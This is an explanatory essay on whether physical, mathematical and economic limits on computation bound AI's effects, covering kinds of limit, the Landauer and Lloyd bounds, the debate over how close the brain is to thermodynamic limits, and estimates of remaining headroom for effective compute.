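# Physical and economic limits on AI, and whether a limit on value bounds the outcome

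## What kinds of limit there are, and what they are supposed to show

Physics, mathematics and economics all limit what the machines that run AI can do. Chips need energy and give off heat, some problems require more steps than any computer could ever take, and a company that wants more chips needs a manufacturer and the money to pay for them. Some writers conclude from such limits that AI's effects on the world will be modest. Others agree that the limits exist but think they are far above anything that people or present machines can do, so they reject that conclusion.

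The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate the things that might have a limit, each of which leads to the next. Hardware performs computation. Computation produces capability, meaning what a system can do when given a task. Capability produces effects in the world, such as a new drug or a break-in at a bank's computers. Those effects lead to economic output, the goods and services that people pay for, and output leads to value, meaning how good the outcome is for anyone. Some philosophers hold that value itself has a maximum.

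### From hardware to value

Computer scientists count AI computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these steps a machine takes each second. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million.

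An AI model needs computation at two stages. Developers first train it by running a program that works through a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. They train a given model once, but running it, which engineers call inference, takes computation every time somebody asks it a question or gives it a job. A shortage of chips can therefore keep developers from training a better model or keep users from running many copies of an existing one.

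If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, the same chips can do the work of twice as many. This is usually recorded as effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from software. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates the growth of effective compute from three trends of the past decade. The computation that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of training methods about 3 times. Their product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a factor of ten a year and describes as very uncertain. If chips stopped improving and spending stopped rising, effective compute would still triple each year for as long as the software gains continued. Those gains might not last long, though, because researchers need computation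 to test new methods.

A limit at one link of the chain need not carry over to the next, most simply because each link also depends on other things. Capability depends on software and data as well as chips, so a limit on chips need not limit capability, and more chips need not raise it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, imagines an AI system with unlimited effective compute and doubts that it would excel at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Where no such check exists, performance might level off however much computation developers add.

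A limit on AI's capability would also not necessarily limit its effects. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if present trends held, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, even without growing investment. After ten years at that rate, a job that now costs a billion dollars would cost a little under a thousand. Even if no future model were more capable than today's best, AI's effects would keep growing as more people could afford to use it. The trend may well not last ten years, and newer models may need more computation per task, which would reduce the savings, but a shorter period of falling costs would also increase AI's effects.

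### Four kinds of limit

People use the word "limit" for at least four different things, and an argument that starts from one of them often ends with another.

A *hard limit* is a bound set by physical law or mathematics that no design can pass. For example, nobody on the Earth's surface can be more than about 20,000 kilometres from home, because that is half way round the Earth, and better aircraft do not change the figure. For ordinary computers, one such bound is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must produce.

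A *practical limit* comes from present technology, cost, supply or time, and it may move. A restaurant with forty seats can serve only forty people at once, until the owner expands into the shop next door. Most limits that AI developers run into are practical, such as too few chips, too little electricity or too little good training data. Practical limits can be far below hard ones. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network (the type of program behind today's AI) may fall far short of the best program that could run on the same hardware. Progress might also stall before it reaches the best chip or the best neural network, because of some weakness in the AI system that began the process.

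*Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. For example, doubling the height of a sand heap that keeps its shape takes eight times the sand, but the heap has no maximum height as long as more sand is added. AI research also seems to have diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that researchers can find each idea only once and have already used some of the easy ones, such as deleting duplicated text from training data or better balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. Each further improvement therefore takes more effort. The paper treats this as an obstacle that a large enough supply of AI researchers could overcome, and works out the conditions under which they would.

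A *limit on speed* restricts how fast something grows, but not how large it can get. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially and has no ceiling, but the saver will not experience a "wealth explosion". The money takes about seventy years to double.

Limits on speed matter most in the debate over an intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems doing AI research could set off rapid and accelerating progress. Ord's argument depends on what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to complete one loop of AI improving AI. An agent can rewrite the software that surrounds it within seconds, but improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. The short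 loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so their gains probably run out unless the long loops are completed too. If the generation time has a minimum and each loop improves the system by a fixed percentage, growth accelerates for a while and then settles into a steady exponential, which might still be very fast by human standards.

Of the kinds of limit, people most easily confuse diminishing returns with a maximum. If a chess player repeatedly meets the same opponent, we can call the number of games the player wins for each one lost *x*, ignoring draws. The base-10 logarithm of *x* rises by one whenever *x* grows tenfold, so it has diminishing returns but no maximum. The share of games the player wins, *x*/(1+*x*), also has diminishing returns, but it can't exceed 1.

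| *x* (wins per loss) | log₁₀ *x* | *x*/(1+*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.999999 |

Both curves show diminishing returns. The slope of the logarithm is proportional to 1/*x* and the slope of the fraction is 1/(1+*x*)², so each extra unit of *x* adds less and less to either. But the logarithm has no maximum, since it reaches any number *N* when *x* = 10^*N*, while the fraction always stays below 1. Evidence of diminishing returns is therefore not evidence of a ceiling. In practice the difference can matter less, because a logarithm of 100 needs an *x* of 10¹⁰⁰, which no real supply of chips could provide.

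The three columns also describe the same player. Ord makes this point with Elo ratings, the standard scores for chess, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. When a chess program's Elo rating climbs in a straight line, its wins per loss grow exponentially, while its share of games won levels off towards 100%. It isn't obvious which of these is the "real" rate of progress, so a graph may flatten only because the chosen measure has a maximum.

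Even when a score is close to its maximum, there may be much left to gain further along the chain. Suppose a job has a thousand steps, all of which must go right. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job about four times in 100,000 attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, lets it finish more than a third of the time.

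### The inference from limits to modest effects

Put in its barest form, the argument that limits make for modest effects has three premises:

1. Some quantity on which AI depends, such as computation, data or intelligence, has a maximum.
2. That maximum lies near the level of present systems or of human beings.
3. The effects of AI rise and fall with that quantity.

Therefore the effects of AI will be modest.

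*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to stating it in this form. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, begins with bacteria that multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the dish, and says that all exponential growth eventually meets a constraint. The author rightly adds that this settles little by itself, since a limit that AI reached only after using up the universe would not be reassuring. The argument depends on the claim that the limits will bind within roughly a factor of ten of the level of human knowledge. The author gives three reasons: chips are improving more slowly, developers have already used much of the best text, and new knowledge requires experiments, which take time in the physical world. The essay concludes that AI will probably level off at something like a very intelligent person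 who holds all of human knowledge in mind, and that the danger is smaller than many people fear.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Even people who use mathematical models in which AI capability becomes infinite at a fixed date tacitly assume that something will intervene, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. He gives the standard equation for growth that levels off, in which a quantity *A* grows at the rate *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, with *K* as the ceiling. Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *k*(1 − *A*/*K*). If the ceiling is a thousand times the present level, growth today is 0.1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, and if it is a million times the present level, growth is 0.0001% slower. No record of past progress is precise enough to tell these cases apart. One can be certain that a curve will flatten and have almost no idea where,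 so the second premise needs separate evidence, from physics or from the study of particular tasks.

One commenter on the essay made this same argument. The commenter also expected an S-shaped curve, but thought it would level off far above human ability, and noted that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second while computers run much faster.

The third premise can fail in two ways. Effects may keep growing after the quantity has stopped, as when a billion-dollar job becomes cheap. They may also lag far behind a quantity that is still rising. The essay argues that an AI a thousand times smarter than people would be little better at forecasting the weather or an enemy's next move. If that is right, effects could be modest even if intelligence is nowhere near a ceiling. This is a different argument from the one about ceilings, though the two are often made together.

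Tim Dettmers, known for methods of running AI models on less hardware, makes the most forceful recent case for modest effects in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He attacks the idea of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which most writers take to mean a system that matches people across a wide range of mental work. He complains that people in the field treat computation as an abstraction, though moving data around a chip takes space and energy. Steady progress, he says, needs exponentially growing resources. Chips used to improve fast enough to hide this, but he thinks they no longer do, and in December 2025 he estimated that one or perhaps two years of scaling remained. He still expects people to use AI everywhere, as they use computers and the internet, but he rejects the idea of runaway improvement. He thinks a superintelligence would fill gaps in what people can already do without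 extending the frontier.

Others argue from limits to narrower conclusions. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses the physics of computation to argue against one scenario, in which an AI goes from the ability of a single person to that of a civilisation within days or hours. Someone could accept that argument and still expect the same change to happen over ten years. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reports that some people dismiss AGI because of what running a human-level system on chips would require. The "normal technology" view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, holds that even AGI may matter no more than the internet or the smartphone and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. That view does not depend on where the limits of computation lie.

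On the other side, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presents a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Fu argues that developers use present chips so poorly that designing software and hardware together more effectively could improve performance by another order of magnitude. Together AI has a commercial interest in this claim, but engineers can check it. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together, and they add that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Ord is harder to place, because he thinks a ceiling could lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point but also warns people who expect an intelligence explosion that it might stop well short of perfect rationality.

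## The physical limits of computation, and how near the brain comes to them

Physics sets hard limits on the heat a computer must give off, its speed, its memory and the time a signal takes to cross it, however engineers build it. Most of these limits are so far beyond anything people can build that we can learn almost nothing about AI from them. The limit on heat is the closest to what people can build. Brains also compute and give off heat, so several writers have used this limit to estimate how much more efficient than a brain a machine could be. Some think it could be about a million times more efficient, while others put the figure nearer ten.

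### The heat from erasing a bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. If a bit is stored as a particle in a box, where the left half means 0 and the right half means 1, erasing it means getting the particle into the left half without checking where it started.

Physicists measure how many arrangements a system might be in by its entropy, *S* = *k* ln *W*. Here *W* is the number of equally likely arrangements, ln is the natural logarithm, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The Landauer limit follows in four steps:

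1. Before the erasure, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. That makes *W* = 2, so the entropy is *k* ln 2.
2. Afterwards the bit is certainly 0. Now *W* = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero. It has fallen by *k* ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least *k* ln 2.
4. Heat *Q* that flows into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*. So *Q* must be at least *kT* ln 2.

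At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. This maximum assumes that the computer erases each bit very slowly.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains why erasing a bit produces heat. Under the basic laws of physics, two different starting states never merge into one, so a record of the bit's old value must survive somewhere. If the record is in another part of the computer's memory, the computer has only moved the bit. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, the erasure has produced heat.

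Refrigerating a computer does not lower the total minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The limit is proportional to temperature, so at 30 kelvin the erasure itself takes a tenth as much energy as at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs nine joules of work to move one joule of heat from 30 kelvin up to 300, which brings the total back to the room-temperature figure. Running colder would save energy only where the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space.

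Not everyone accepts the derivation. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), an online notebook entry, calls the result "somewhat disputed". *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle* says that some people think the principle is wrong or widely misunderstood, but that experiments have verified it fairly well. The arguments about the brain below assume the principle and differ in how they apply it.

### Computing without erasing

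In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every step of a computation had to dissipate at least *kT* ln 2 of energy. Lloyd explains that this turned out to be false, because only steps that lose information have to dissipate energy. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, since a second NOT restores the original. AND loses information because it takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three inputs. If the inputs are random, each AND loses about 1.19 bits on average.

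In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation using only steps that can be undone, which is called reversible computing. A reversible computer can compute AND, for example, with an operation on three bits that flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the first two, which are unchanged. Repeating the operation restores the original three bits, so no information has been erased and the Landauer limit does not apply.

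One drawback of reversible computers is that they need extra memory, because they keep the inputs to every step and can't simply delete them to free space. Bennett's solution is to copy the finished result and then run the whole program backwards, which returns the memory holding those inputs to its starting values. This doubles the running time, and the machine still needs enough memory to hold all the stored inputs at the halfway point.

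A program can save memory by undoing its work as it goes. It computes the first half, uses that to compute the second half, and then undoes the first half. It splits each half the same way, and so on down to single stages. Each doubling of the program's length therefore triples the work but adds only one stored checkpoint. For a program of 1,024 (2¹⁰) stages, the machine carries out 59,049 (3¹⁰) stages, so it takes about 58 times as long as an ordinary computer. It needs about 11 checkpoints, while the simple reversible method needs 1,024. According to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, researchers spent decades refining such trade-offs between time and memory.

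Reversible hardware also has to run slowly. When a circuit charges a wire suddenly, it loses about as much energy to heat as it stores on the wire. If it raises the voltage gradually, the heat is inversely proportional to the time taken, so running ten times slower produces a tenth as much heat per operation. Doing the same amount of work each second then takes ten times as many circuits, which raises the cost of the hardware.

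Errors also set a minimum on the heat a computer gives off. Lloyd points out that correcting a mistake means erasing the wrong bit, which produces heat like any other erasure. If one operation in a million goes wrong, a reversible computer might still avoid nearly all the heat, but not all of it. Lloyd reported in 2000 that engineers had already built electronic circuits on reversible principles, which gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones.

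### A computer that weighs one kilogram

A separate limit applies to speed. A computer performs an operation by changing from one state to another, distinguishable state. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a quantum system with average energy *E* takes at least πℏ/(2*E*) to make this change, where ℏ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2*E*/(πℏ) operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ per joule.

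Unlike the Landauer limit, this limit concerns the energy a computer contains, which it need not use up. Dividing the work among many parts does not raise the limit. If a thousand logic gates share the energy equally, each has a thousandth of it and runs a thousand times slower, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

Lloyd applies this to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, about the size of a laptop. By *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of that went into computing, the machine could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

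A computer's memory is limited by how many different states it can be in, since *n* bits need 2^*n* states. Lloyd estimates the limit for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer by treating it as a litre of light with the energy of the whole kilogram, which gives about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. The temperature would be nearly 600 million kelvin, and he compares the inside of the machine to a thermonuclear explosion.

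Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit on the information a region can hold. In bits, it is 2π*RE*/(ℏ*c* ln 2), where *R* is the region's radius, *E* the energy it contains, ℏ the reduced Planck constant and *c* the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, far more than Lloyd's estimate. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's limit. A one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, for which the formula gives 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits.

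| One-kilogram computer, by Lloyd's figures | Operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All mass turned into energy, in one litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
| Compressed into a black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | about 10⁴⁰ | about 10²⁵ |

Signals would also take time to cross the machine. Light needs about a third of a nanosecond to travel ten centimetres, and in that time each bit of the one-litre computer could flip about ten billion times. The machine would therefore suit problems that divide into many separate pieces, but most of it would sit idle on a problem in which each step needs the result of the last. A smaller machine would have shorter delays, and in the black hole they would almost vanish. But it isn't clear that anyone could get an answer out of a black hole, and Lloyd calculates that one of this mass would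 evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

These bounds constrain engineers very little. Almost all the energy in a real laptop is in the mass of its particles, and the known way to release much of it is a nuclear explosion. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong in Lloyd's machine, removing the errors would produce 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach these limits.

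His figure for ordinary matter, 10⁴⁰ operations a second, requires no explosion, but it is still 25 orders of magnitude above the roughly 10¹⁵ simple operations a second that a good AI chip of the early 2020s performs. A machine would run into other problems long before it got that far. At a trillion bits a second, reading out just 10²³ bits one after another would take more than 3,000 years. And if each of the 10⁴⁰ operations erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, over a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. For any computer that erases bits, heat becomes a problem well before the limits on speed and memory do.

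### The brain's energy budget

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so 20 watts allows at most 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every operation in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that.

In 2020 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy interviewed scientists about how much computation the brain does, and some of them discussed this calculation. David Wolpert, who works on the thermodynamics of computation, says it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that replicating the brain's computation would take much more than 10²² FLOP/s (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). He also expects it to overestimate the brain's actual computation by a large margin, because a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along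 its length.

The physicist Jared Kaplan made a similar point to Open Philanthropy. He suggested that using the Landauer limit to bound the brain's computation might be like using the world's population to bound the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election. He still found the bound helpful for answering people who say that we have no idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it would require simulating its biology in great detail.

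Estimates based on what neurons do are much lower. Most start from the number of synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another, and how often each one is active. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell, who has a background in programming graphics chips, estimates that the brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP over thirty years of life. Thirty years is just under a billion seconds, so this comes to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second.

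If we take 10¹⁵ as a middle figure, the brain spends enough energy on each operation to erase almost seven million bits. One could conclude that the brain falls short of the physical limit by nearly seven orders of magnitude. In a 2021 passage that Cannell quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, similarly estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature. To recover from each signal, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions (electrically charged atoms) back across its membrane. Yudkowsky contrasts this with the enzyme ATP synthase, which may be close to 100% efficient. ATP synthase makes the molecule that cells use to carry energy. All life depends on it, and evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to work on it.

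In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel also says it is very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the limit. He says biology can be very efficient in some places and extremely inefficient in others, and mentions cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

### Cannell's case that little room is left

Cannell thinks this comparison is badly wrong. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the practical energy limit for a machine of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limit for a machine of any size. He reasons that a machine that matches the brain will therefore have used up most of the possible improvement. Computers could improve much further after matching the brain only if the brain were far from the limit, for example a million times less efficient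 than it could be.

Cannell first argues that a reliable bit needs more energy than the Landauer limit of *kT* ln 2, which is about 0.018 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). A bit with only that much energy is hard to distinguish from thermal noise, and he gives it a 49% chance of being wrong. With 0.1 eV, the chance of error falls to about 1%. With 1 eV, which is more than fifty times the Landauer limit, it is of the order of *e*^(−1 eV/*kT*), or about 10⁻¹⁷, which is low enough for an ordinary computer.

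Next, he argues that a synapse does far more than flip a bit. It multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, and it also stores that strength and adjusts it as the brain learns. The multiplication is analog, meaning that a physical quantity, such as the number of ions that flow, represents the result. That number fluctuates at random. If *N* ions cross on average, the typical fluctuation is about √*N*, so one can distinguish only about √*N* levels. Eight-bit precision requires 256 levels, so *N* must be about 256², or 65,000.

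Cannell estimates that one eight-bit multiplication takes about 100,000 ions or electrons, each with a little under 0.1 eV, for a total of about 6,000 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He admits that most synapses are less precise than eight bits. But each extra bit of precision takes about four times as much energy, so the precise synapses account for most of the energy used.

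The fibres that connect neurons make up most of the brain's volume, and sending signals along them also takes energy. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of devices, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along. Each device needs enough energy to pass the bit reliably, so sending one bit along a millimetre of wire, which is a million nanometres, takes around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules). He notes that real wires on chips use about this much. For all the fibres in a brain, his estimate is between 0.1 and 1 watt, depending on how reliable the signals have to be.

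His figures for synapses and wiring add up to as much as a couple of watts, while the brain uses 10 to 20. So on this view, the brain could not become a million times more efficient, and perhaps not even a hundred times.

Cannell argues that heat also explains the brain's size and speed. A brain shrunk to a tenth of its width that used the same power would have to shed a hundred times as much heat from every square centimetre of its surface. A brain that used ten watts at a thousand steps a second would use ten kilowatts at a million steps a second, and ten megawatts at a billion, which is near the speed of a computer chip. With a given supply of energy, a designer has to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Cannell thinks the large, slow memory that evolution produced is a good design for a creature that has to remember a lifetime of experience.

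### Objections to the case

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous author DaemonicSigil replies that most of these energy requirements come from particular ways of building a computer. DaemonicSigil agrees that a reliable bit may need a lot of energy to hold it steady, but the machine need not turn all of that energy into heat when it erases the bit. In principle, it can recover all but *kT* ln 2, however reliable the bit has to be.

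Erasing bits in groups could take less energy per bit than erasing them separately. Suppose a hundred bits are linked so that the state in which all of them are 0 has less energy than any other state, by 100*kT* ln 2 + 50*kT*. The first term is the Landauer minimum for erasing a hundred bits. The second reduces the chance of ending in a wrong state to about *e*⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²². The total is about 119*kT*, or 1.2*kT* per bit, whereas erasing each bit separately with the same reliability might take 50*kT* per bit. Such a device is consistent with the second law, but it would be very hard to build and might take far too long to settle into the right state.

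DaemonicSigil also sees no reason why a machine should multiply in analog form just because a synapse does. A digital computer that multiplies two eight-bit numbers and then discards them has to erase only 16 bits. At roughly 0.02 eV per bit, that takes 0.32 eV, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's 6,000 eV. To use so little energy, the circuit would have to perform its intermediate steps reversibly, because an ordinary multiplier erases bits at hundreds of them.

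DaemonicSigil also argues that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could in principle recover the launch energy when slowing it down. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals with very little loss. Cannell had rejected both for short connections, arguing that light's wavelength is about a thousand times too long and that superconductors are impractical. DaemonicSigil accepts the point about light but not the one about superconductors, some of which already work at liquid-nitrogen temperature.

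Cannell answered that he had never denied any of this. He had meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each signal, and he counted the brain as one of them. He wrote that reversible computers might never be practical at room temperature, and in 2023 he thought hardly anyone was working on them apart from one researcher and a few students. He believed Yudkowsky had also meant conventional machines, since the energy used to pump ions would be strange to bring up in a comparison with superconductors. But he accepted a commenter's complaint that "near the thermodynamic limit" sounds like a much stronger claim, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

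The concession turns a claim about a hard limit into one about a practical limit. Because the claim assumes today's kinds of wire and logic, it is a forecast about engineering. It may well be right, but thermodynamics alone does not support it.

In the dispute over wiring, critics thought Cannell's physics was wrong even for conventional machines. Three people, including Cannell, put up prize money for checking his claims. The post *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) announced awards of $150 each to four of his critics.

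Steven Byrnes, one of the four, rejected the idea that a wire is a chain of devices, each copying a bit to the next. He considered a wire a tenth of a millimetre long on which the voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal travels the length of that wire in about a picosecond, a hundredth of the time the voltage takes to rise. The voltage therefore rises along the whole wire together, so every part always holds the same bit and no bits are copied or erased.

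Another winner, who writes as spxtr, looked for a real cable that breaks Cannell's limit and chose a hundred-metre coaxial cable, the kind that connects radio equipment. If one watt goes in, less than a tenth of it comes out, and the rest turns into heat. From the strength of the signal and the noise, spxtr calculates that the cable could carry 160 billion bits a second. The heat is then about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some two hundred times less than the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gives as the minimum with complex error correction. The cable is about two centimetres thick, too thick to use on a chip or in a skull, but it still counts against the limit because a law of nature would have to hold for thick wires too.

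Cannell's figure fits real chips well, which Byrnes and spxtr explain with ordinary electronics. A millimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads. Charging it to one volt stores ½*CV*², or 100 femtojoules, which the circuit loses when it resets the wire. That energy depends on the voltage, which engineers choose to suit their transistors. Heat makes the wire's voltage fluctuate by only about 0.14 millivolts, so a three-millivolt signal would still be clear and would use about a hundred-thousandth of the energy. Today's transistors can't work with signals that small. This is a serious obstacle, but it is a limitation of current transistors and could change.

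The contest's organiser had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but became much more sceptical of it after the debate. He still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible. He called himself a layman on the subject, so his change of mind is weak evidence.

Cannell's argument from heat has a similar weakness. He begins with the temperature that a brain would reach if it could only radiate its heat away, as in a vacuum. Real brains and chips pass their heat to a moving fluid. About three quarters of a litre of blood flows through a brain each minute, carrying off 20 watts while warming by less than half a degree. A machine's coolant that could warm by forty degrees would remove about a hundred times as much heat with a similar flow.

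Cannell is right that cooling gets harder as a machine shrinks. A brain a tenth as wide would have a hundredth of the surface area. Its wires would be ten times shorter and use less energy, but its synapses would use as much as before, so each square centimetre would have to lose between ten and a hundred times as much heat. This looks possible with good cooling, which suggests that machines could be much smaller and faster than brains, though cooling would not reduce the energy each operation uses.

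### What counts as an operation

Much of the disagreement is about what a synapse does. A commenter on the award post argued that people should not compare synaptic operations with FLOPS. A rating of a million FLOPS means, roughly, that a machine can do a million arithmetic operations a second on whatever numbers its user supplies. Nobody can give a brain a list of numbers and have its synapses multiply them. Similarly, a supercomputer may need 10¹⁵ steps to simulate the wind blowing over a hill, but we wouldn't say that the wind had done 10¹⁵ multiplications.

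Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ eight-bit multiplications a second on 20 watts. How close it is to the physical limit then depends on the minimum energy we assume each multiplication needs. A textbook eight-bit digital multiplier has about 320 logic gates, made from about 2,000 transistors, and each gate erases roughly one bit. Cannell assumes about ten short pieces of wire per transistor.

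| What one operation must cost | Energy per operation | Power at 10¹⁵ a second | Brain's 20 watts, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a single bit | 0.02 eV | 0.000003 W | 7 million |
| Erasing two eight-bit inputs, with reversible logic inside | 0.3 eV | 0.00005 W | 400,000 |
| Erasing one bit at each gate of an ordinary multiplier | 6 eV | 0.001 W | 20,000 |
| Moving 100,000 ions or electrons in an analog device | 6,000 eV | 1 W | 20 |
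| Spending 1 eV on every transistor and piece of wire | 20,000 eV | 3 W | 6 |

The room for improvement varies by a factor of about a million across the rows, although the brain is the same in each. Yudkowsky's estimate of half a million is close to the second row, though he reached it in a different way, and Cannell's view corresponds to the last two. If the brain does only 10¹⁴ operations a second, every figure in the last column is ten times larger.

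The third row is perhaps the most useful for judging Cannell's claim, because it uses ordinary irreversible logic. Even so, it leaves a factor of 20,000. To reach his figures from there, one has to assume either that every bit uses fifty times the Landauer limit and every nanometre of wire uses as much energy as a transistor, or that the machine must multiply in analog form. Engineers may never find a way round all these constraints, but the laws of physics don't rule it out.

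Cannell's best evidence that they won't is the record of the chip industry. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he argues that if the brain were a million times less efficient than it could be, it would be odd for chips to stop shrinking while brains still had the advantage, and he thinks chips are doing that now. This is a reason to expect slow progress from silicon transistors, but it is weaker evidence about other designs.

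None of these figures covers software, and better software could raise a machine's effective compute even if its hardware were no better than the brain's. Cannell sets software aside in *Brain Efficiency*, and in a later exchange he called his case that the brain's software is also efficient "softer and less quantitative".

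## How much room is left above today's AI systems

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far better software, better chips and more power could together raise effective compute. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change the world, calls the estimate a rough research note and says it is less confident in the methods and conclusions. But the note is short and sets out its main steps, so anyone can redo the calculations.

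The gains from software, chip technology and power multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Power times FLOP per joule gives FLOP per second, because a watt is one joule per second, and software gains multiply the result. Forethought estimates about 12 orders of magnitude from software, about 6 from chip technology and about 5 from power on Earth, or 23 in total. Using all the Sun's output would add 9 more, bringing the total to 32. These estimates leave out laws, politics and every other human constraint, and Forethought acknowledges that progress could slow long before reaching these limits.

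### Software

Forethought estimates that a human brain does 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning, which is the middle of the range Cannell gives for thirty years of life. It assumes that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP, because training computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the trained GPT-6 were about as capable as a person, it would have used 100,000 times as much computation as the brain. Software that learned as efficiently as a brain would therefore cut training computation by that factor.

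The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives studying, much of what they read and hear is poor material, and they can share what they know only through language. Evolution also found the brain's design by blind search. For these reasons, Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, a range it takes from Davidson and Houlden (2025). This brings the total to 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

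OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026, but nobody has published an estimate of the computation that went into it. We can still check how much the assumption of 10²⁹ FLOP matters by trying a larger figure. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4, could be feasible by 2030. Using that figure raises the first step from 5 to 5.3 and the midpoint from 12 to 12.3.

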